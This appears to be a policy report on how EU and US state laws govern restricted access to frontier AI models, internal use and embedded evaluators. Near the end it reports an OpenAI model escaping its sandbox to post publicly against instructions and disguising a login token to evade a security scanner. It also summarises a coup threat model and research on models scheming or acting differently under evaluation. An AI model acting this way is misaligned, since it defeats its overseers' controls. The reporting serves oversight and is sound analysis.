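The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Providers can use it to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), covers documentation for authorities and for companies building on a model. It includes a standard form that shows whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or those companies. The form makes it easier to compare providers' usage terms, but it has no field for decisions about individual customers.

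The safety chapter is more useful for understanding restricted releases. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, describing the model's risks and the measures taken to address them. The chapter lists limiting API access to vetted users as one such measure. If Anthropic relies on selecting its users to keep a model's risk acceptable, it should explain that in its report. CMS says signatories must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before they place a model on the EU market, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

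According to Arab48, the Code's signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act also binds both companies, but where they have not accepted the Code, they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

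### Five months without Mythos

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, European authorities knew almost nothing about the model, while the UK was already running its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. By 7 May, Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times. That day, their spokesman Thomas Regnier said the company had to be transparent and reduce the risks its services might pose, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). He insisted that the issue was not access, because the EU had passed laws to deal with such risks. His argument was only partly convincing, since the Commission could not enforce the relevant law for another three months. Spain had meanwhile asked Brussels for more coordination over Mythos.

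Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. The following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA spokesman said Anthropic had offered access but the two sides were still settling the conditions. One open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to European systems while ENISA used the model (Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*).

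The other difficulty was the US government's permission, which Anthropic had told the Commission it needed to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. The article also reports that EU officials had spent the previous week discussing access with the administration. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* instead reports that the Commission was told to seek permission. Neither article names an official who said this or cites a document, and Mint's headline announced access three months too early, so the details are uncertain.

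The report is still plausible, because the White House had reportedly objected to a wider release that spring. But no published rule required permission at the time. The export controls came only on 12 June, and Executive Order 14409 was voluntary. If Anthropic did say that it needed permission, it was probably describing a request from officials or an understanding with them. Blaming Washington may also have been convenient while Anthropic was still negotiating its own terms.

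When the export controls arrived, the EU lost an offer of access rather than access itself, because the conditions were still unsettled. News reports in June had nonetheless counted ENISA among the new Glasswing members, and Chatham House wrote that the EU lost its access. Foreign institutions' access remained unresolved after the controls ended on 30 June, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, and reportedly neither did the UK AI Security Institute.

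OpenAI had moved faster, and the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, according to Mint. But that model was mainly a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, so the company and the US government had less reason to hesitate.

By September, more than five weeks had passed since the Commission gained the power to demand access to models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had said that such access would become mandatory from August where necessary (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention Article 92. The new power may still have helped, since Anthropic knew the Commission could use it if the talks failed.

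ENISA got access to Mythos by agreement, after negotiating the type and scope of that access, and the agreement did not include the latest version. By contrast, the AI Office chooses the purpose of an evaluation under Article 92, and a provider that refuses access to the model risks a fine. These evaluations also require people and equipment. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on safety, and in September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Another US export control could also leave Anthropic unable to obey Article 92 without breaking American law.

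### Whether Mythos was on the EU market

Most of the Act's duties begin when a provider first makes a model available on the EU market, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the definition of making a model available, which is supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The definition sets no minimum number of customers and does not require the model to be on public sale. One European company using Mythos commercially would seem to be enough, even if it used free credits from Anthropic.

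It is unclear whether there was such a company in April. All the named launch partners were American, and Anthropic did not name the rest. An American partner might have let engineers in Dublin use the model on its own code, but the definition does not settle whether that would count as Anthropic supplying the model on the EU market.

CMS thought it was unclear whether the EU had any authority over Mythos at that stage. It also thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Glasswing probably did not count as such testing. That reading seems generous to Anthropic, because the partners were using Mythos to find and repair flaws in software that people already relied on, and Anthropic had set a price for continued use.

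Mythos 5 is a much easier case because it shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which was on general sale, including in Europe. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's further work on a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. On that reading, the shared model came onto the EU market with Fable 5, even if no European organisation had Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could reply that it had never supplied Mythos 5 in the EU, but it would then have to argue that two versions of one model count as separate models. The guidelines, though not binding, suggest otherwise.

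CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wrote in mid-June that the existing legal text mostly covers a case like Mythos. CMS was more doubtful, but it was writing about Mythos Preview, before Fable 5 existed, so both could be right.

The answer determines when Anthropic had to have documentation ready for the AI Office and for companies building on the model, and when it had to complete the Code's risk assessment, which must come before the model reaches the market. At least one duty starts earlier: a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. Orrick noted that the Commission had promised to clarify what providers must do for it during development, but that its guidelines contain no significant explanation. This gap matters for restricted releases. If a company keeps a model off the EU market altogether, the Commission may have little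 information beyond the notification, even though criminals could still use the model against European networks.

### The information requests of August 2026

In late August the Commission sent its first binding requests for information under the Act. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier if they were in the news on 26 August.

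One set of questions, on safety, covered model security, independent evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other covered training data and copyright. According to Mondaq, the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, which had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Other reports give 30 as the total for both sets, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

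The safety questions came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before the public knew, an official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At that point, the Commission did not yet have any power to compel an answer.

The Commission at first declined to name the recipients or their countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). Two days later the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab48 reported no finding or penalty. A request is a preliminary step and does not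 mean a company has broken the law.

Published descriptions of the requests do not mention how providers choose their users. The questions about monitoring and outside evaluation come closest, since a company's answers might describe how it checks on its customers or which outside testers it gives access to. According to etailment, the Commission also declined in September to discuss particular model versions and their availability in the EU, so a European bank could not have learned from the Commission whether to expect Mythos 5.1.

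Virkkunen said in October that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That position is consistent with giving Mythos to ENISA, which needed it to understand the threat. But European banks wanted the model to defend themselves, and by her reasoning, Anthropic might have been right to withhold it from most of them.

### A usage policy and a refusal

Suppose a French bank applies for Mythos and Anthropic turns it down. The AI Office can clearly obtain the model's usage policy, because Annex XI lists it, and can also ask how Anthropic distributes the model. It is less clear whether the Office can find out why Anthropic refused the bank.

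The words "methods of distribution" give the AI Office a limited basis for asking about access decisions. Anthropic could answer in one line that it provides Mythos through an API to selected organisations. The AI Office could argue that, for a model with this risk profile, the description is incomplete without the selection criteria. Even that argument would not cover individual decisions, because a list of applicants is hard to describe as a method.

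Article 91 offers a better route because it lets the AI Office request additional information needed to assess compliance. If Anthropic tells the AI Office that careful selection of users keeps the risk of Mythos acceptable, the AI Office has to be able to check that the selection is careful. It could ask who applies the criteria and how they verify applicants, and then ask for the file on a particular company. The same reasoning would support asking about users whose access Anthropic has withdrawn for misuse.

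The argument is strongest for organisations that Anthropic admitted, because admitting an impostor would show that the safeguard had failed. Refusing a respectable bank does not make misuse of the model more likely. To extend the argument to refusals, the Commission would have to argue that leaving European banks and hospitals without the model makes them easier targets and so increases the systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public security, but the harm has to come from the model's own capabilities, and a bank without Mythos may be in danger mainly from attackers using some other model. The Commission might find it easier to justify asking for a sample of refusals, to check that Anthropic applies its criteria consistently.

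Anthropic could object that the Commission must state its purpose, and that asking why one bank was refused is not an assessment of compliance. That objection would be fair if the request covered only that bank. Anthropic could also truthfully answer that it has no written reasons, because the documentation rules do not require a provider to record why it accepted or refused anyone. The Commission can demand an explanation afterwards, but by then the people who made the decision may have forgotten their reasons or revised them to sound better.

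EU competition law, which the Commission also enforces, may suit the bank better because it deals directly with refusals to supply, though mostly by dominant companies. Neither law helps much if the refusal came from the US government. Article 91 binds the provider, so the Commission could ask Anthropic what US officials had told it, but could not require the Commerce Department or the White House to give their reasons.

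## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider has to show officials its usage policy if they ask. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish the general restrictions on a model, so hospitals and other members of the public can read them too. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three state laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, and none deals directly with who gets access to a model.

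### Which developers and which releases

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a frontier model. AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

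The main public duty begins when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. As under the EU's Act, deployment requires no minimum number of customers and no public sale. The restricted releases of 2026 therefore seem to count as deployments, provided the models exceeded the computing threshold.

Supplying a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. This clearly exempts tests by CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. The first Glasswing partners are a harder case, because many had Mythos Preview for weeks before the April announcement. If they were mainly using it to repair their own software, Anthropic had already deployed the model and its report was due before the announcement, but not if they were mainly testing the model. They were probably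 doing both. The same question may arise for trusted partners under Executive Order 14409.

### What the transparency report contains

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses, and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses of the frontier model". Large developers also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. Developers can put this information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

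Little of the information the statute requires concerns access, as Mythos 5 shows. Anthropic could fill in most of the relevant headings from its public statements. It released the model on 9 June 2026 for cyber-defence work by vetted organisations. Its general restrictions include its usage policy and its bar on certain regions and on companies with majority owners there. Anthropic could add that it selects the users, but the statute may not require that, because choosing who may use a model is not clearly a "condition on uses".

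A Californian official would learn from such a report that Anthropic had restricted the model and roughly what the model was for, but not who had access to it. If Anthropic had refused an application from a hospital in Sacramento, it would not have to report the application, the reason for the refusal or who made the decision. It could also leave out the confidentiality clauses that the first Mythos partners signed, because a promise not to discuss a programme is hardly a restriction on how to use the model, even if every partner had the same clause.

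Exceptions to the general restrictions are a bigger omission. The Pentagon used Claude under a looser policy than Anthropic's commercial customers did, and a report that listed only those restrictions could be accurate without revealing this. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. State officials are therefore least likely to learn about the Pentagon's terms, which caused the most controversy.

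The developer also has considerable discretion over which versions need a report. The statute does not define a "substantially modified" model, but it requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change counts as substantial. Anthropic could argue that a single report covers Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse less, which looks more like a substantial modification, but OpenAI is the first to judge whether it is one.

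A developer can change who has access to a model without publishing a new report. Anthropic switched Mythos 5 off on 12 June, and by the end of November OpenAI had closed its Daybreak Red tier to applications from individuals. Neither change involved a new or modified model. A large developer must publish and justify any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, but the framework does not have to describe customer tiers.

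### What only the state sees

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. They matter because a company may use its strongest model for months before anyone outside can.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Office receives the company's summary of its own assessment, and may learn from it that the company considers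 the risk low without learning which employees can use the model or who approved their access.

California's *SB 53* (2025) limits the internal-use summaries to officials with a specific need to know and exempts them from the state's public records law. The Office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. The clause that allows this does not mention the summaries, so legislators may have no easy way to read them.

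Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days, or warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under the law's narrow definition, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury or meets another test, such as catastrophic harm. The reported unauthorised use of Mythos would probably not qualify. From January 2027 the Office will publish yearly figures on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

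A developer may also redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not give officials a specific right to read that text, though the Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

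For access, the most useful part of the clause is that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework. If a provider writes that it will give a dangerous model only to verified organisations, it violates the law when it gives the model to an organisation it hasn't checked. The provider can reduce this risk by promising less in the framework, for example by writing that it applies "appropriate" controls. Refusing to give a suitable hospital access would rarely break the framework.

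SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send each person who uses it a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

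SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably cover a safety manager who saw an executive give a partner access to Mythos without the promised checks. They probably would not cover a salesperson who saw the company refuse a hospital access to please the hospital's competitor. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but favouring a customer does not by itself violate SB 53.

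### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Both states borrowed heavily from California, and the main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
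|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

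New York's most distinctive addition is a registration requirement. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened its registration portal, and that a spokesperson would not explain how the state planned to act against companies that did not register.

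A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. This could show officials what stakes the cloud companies hold. If officials also had a customer list, they could check whether a developer favours its investors, but developers do not have to include one in the statement. The threshold for publicly traded companies is 50%, so their filings will show much less about who owns them.

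The statement must also name three contacts. The first is responsible for receiving questions from the state. Anthropic disclosed less when it announced its Mythos selections, naming no one who had made them. But the person who answers the state's questions need not have any authority over access.

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run the system. DIGIT must agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, whereas in California the company sets it. The New York State Legislature's amending bill, *A. 9449*, also lets DIGIT share these summaries with other public bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. More officials can therefore see how a company assesses its internal risks, but the public still cannot. Penalties rise to $3 million for violations after the first, and the act gives private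 parties no right to sue.

Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, the first such state requirement, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* both give 1 January 2028 as the start of the audits, though Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) gives 2027. Developers must publish a redacted report, send copies to state authorities, and keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

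An auditor could learn things about access that the other reports leave out. If a developer's safety framework relies on vetting users, an auditor, like the EU's AI Office, has good reason to check how the developer vetted the users it admitted, but less reason to look at refusals. Customer names might be redacted. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so the auditor's independence matters a great deal.

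### California's new rules for auditors

California addressed that problem on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and must have suitable expertise. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

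California will therefore regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one, while Illinois requires the audit. A developer may well hire one firm that meets both states' requirements. Neither California bill requires auditors to examine refusals of access, but a customer could rely more on a registered auditor's assessment than on a company's own assurance.

### Federal attempts to override the states

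The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws for a year but has not obtained a federal statute that overrides them. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law.

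The pressure has still had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May with a weaker version before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In February, the White House wrote to the Utah senate's majority leader that a state bill similar to SB 53 was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate.

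Congress could do more damage to these laws, or protect them. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state laws mainly cover these subjects, though it could be argued that the word "new" spares existing duties. The bill would be more likely to block a later state rule requiring records of access decisions.

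On 19 November Trahan published a summary that would turn the clause into a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would stand. The full text was still not public at the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their victory makes a federal minimum more likely, but Trump could still veto the bill.

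The industry has a fair argument for uniform rules. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said on 1 December that inconsistent state laws are especially expensive for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker for these three laws because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws substantially harmonised and thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice. A developer that reported every incident within 72 hours would meet the usual deadline in all three states. California has accepted part of the argument for uniformity, since SB 53 stops cities and counties in the state from adding new rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

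### How much published terms are worth

Publishing general restrictions takes a developer very little extra work, because it has to write a usage policy for its customers anyway and can include the required details in a system card. The duty also applies to frontier developers with less revenue, so customers can compare their terms with those of the large companies. Legislators can also ask about published rules. For example, a member of Congress who reads that a model may not be used for mass surveillance can ask the Pentagon whether its contract contains the same limit.

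The objection is that general terms reveal little when a provider decides access one customer at a time. Two companies could publish identical restrictions even if one chose customers by security need and the other favored its friends. Anthropic's disclosures support the objection. It published its grounds for selection in June 2026 and much more detailed requirements in October, but SB 53 does not clearly require either and would not have prevented Anthropic from keeping them private.

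Requiring companies to publish their terms is still worth the burden, because a company that now explains itself voluntarily may stop. But the requirement sets a baseline mainly for usage terms, and much less for access rights. New York has the clearest way to extend it, because DIGIT may consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency, in keeping with the act's purpose. DIGIT could plausibly ask developers how they select users for a dangerous model, since poor selection could give the model to people who would misuse it. It would have a harder time justifying a demand for every refusal, because the act is about catastrophic risk, and refusing a bank access, for example, would not usually cause a catastrophe. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* listed neither kind of disclosure among the main requirements in late November 2026.

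## Access inside the companies, outside evaluators and the White House Accord

The main public duty California places on developers begins when they make a model available to a third party. By then, their own staff may have been using it for months. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic developed between January and March 2024 and released in June. Staff have to test a new model before release, and many AI researchers need the best available model for their own work. Staff may also get versions with fewer safeguards than customers do. OpenAI has written that it trains its research-only models not to refuse, even if the answer would be unsafe.

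AI agents are early users too. They carry out long tasks on the company's computers, sometimes with passwords and permission to run code, so a list of employees with access would not show everything a model can reach. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

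Most rules about releases do not cover access inside the companies. The review period in Executive Order 14409 and most of the EU's duties depend on a release, so a company that keeps a model to itself avoids both. The states will, however, receive confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. The export order of June 2026 was an odd exception because it applied to Anthropic's own staff, but it did not affect an American employee who had no need for either model.

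### From exclusive access to a coup

Davidson and colleagues think that control over internal access could eventually let a few people seize a country, even an established democracy. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse, and even dictators depend on them.
2. AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking could replace much of that cooperation.
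3. Access to such AI may narrow to a few companies, and to a few people within them.
4. Those people could then act without anyone who might refuse or report them.

Replacing people on this scale would take many copies of a model. One estimate is that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each working around the clock.

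The authors expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading companies, and governments may merge the remaining projects for security reasons. AI that can do AI research might also give the leader a large advantage. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after AI fully automates that research will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that happened, a delay of a few months between internal use and release would leave publicly available systems far behind the company's internal ones.

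Access within a company could narrow for respectable reasons. As a model becomes more dangerous, fewer employees should have full access to it. But a chief executive could demand an exemption to work faster or reduce legal liability, and a head of state could demand one on national security grounds. Once AI did most of the research, the company would also no longer need to give human researchers access.

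To prevent this, the authors want companies to disclose who is using AI, for what and with how much computing power, particularly for military work and AI research. Computing power matters because the same model can perform much better with more of it. OpenAI's o1, for example, went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics exam. The public would see a redacted version of the disclosure, while the full version would go to a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors, who would check its accuracy.

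### How well the premises hold

The restricted releases of 2026 support the premise that companies will withhold dangerous capabilities from the public. But Davidson and colleagues had themselves recommended giving hacking capabilities first to those who secure critical systems, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos. They object only when the group of users is so small that nobody in it can check the others.

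It is less clear that the number of leading companies will shrink. The paper notes that the most expensive models came from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty since. It also says that cheaper methods and theft could help others catch up, but argues that the pressures towards concentration are stronger. So far, a lead in hacking ability seems to last months rather than years, judging by Anthropic's own forecast for Mythos.

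The hardest premise to accept is that a small group could do without other people. Technicians run the data centres, other companies supply the chips and electricity, and armies still consist mostly of soldiers. The paper says that the danger depends on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025. It also argues that a plotter would not have to replace everyone, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of it. That is true, but those battalions consisted of people, and no AI system has yet been shown to be able to replace them.

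A plotter would also have to trust the AI. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, one participant argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because few humans would be left to control it. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it also makes a careless attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

Disclosure is weak against an executive powerful enough to abuse a model, because he may also be powerful enough to leave his own name out of the records. The authors concede that a leader could remove many of their safeguards. They suggest security measures that bind even the most senior staff, such as requiring several people to approve the use of a model without safeguards. They also warn that logs slow down work and could become evidence against the company in court. That legal risk may discourage a company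 from keeping logs, but regulators would find the evidence useful.

None of this makes a coup likely, and the authors make no claim about how many leaders would attempt one. Records of internal use would still be worth having because they could show other misuse, such as an executive lending a hacking model to a friend's business.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Apollo wants to know whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors while a company is using them internally. Its earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of an evaluation affects its behaviour, so a model that passes its tests may behave differently once staff start using it. Davidson and colleagues worry instead about a model that obeys the wrong person, which calls for different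 protections. Software that monitors a model for disobedience does little about an executive whose orders the model follows. Requiring two people to approve access is meant to stop such an executive, but it does little about a model that has deceived them both.

### OpenAI's internal pause

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn a model from its own staff and later restored their access. The model could work by itself for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited number of staff used the model.

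In one internal test, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the internet, and then posted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

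In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it used a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote openly that this was to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of single actions and can stop the session. In replays of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. They missed some minor incidents, including a failed attempt to log in to other employees' computing environments.

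OpenAI deserves credit for publishing embarrassing details that nobody outside seems to have demanded, but its post says little about the access decision. It attributes the decision to "we" without naming a person or committee, and it doesn't give the date of the pause or the number of employees affected. Access began to return "several weeks" before 20 July, so the public heard about the pause only after it was over. The post does not mention telling any government. Officials may have heard informally, or from a confidential summary under California's law, but an outsider cannot tell.

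The new monitor's alerts help with only one of the two fears about internal use. When the monitor stops a session, it alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. That works well if the model has gone against the user's wishes, but if the user is misusing the model, the alert goes to the wrong person. OpenAI may have other checks for that case, but the post does not describe them.

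### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Testing a finished model from outside has limits. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers often cannot predict from their tests how a model will behave in the world. One complicating factor is who gets access to the model.

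Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators would watch models in training, speak to employees and follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

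Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

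The main dispute was over publication. On 5 October, both AI companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. Within days, Anthropic's position reportedly softened. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access.

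OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. The details about Apollo come from its own announcement and press reports, chiefly Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

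| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, records of interventions |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information with technical, security or intellectual property obstacles |
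| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Public reports, including on the limits of the work |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the narrower tasks of OpenAI's other assessors. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

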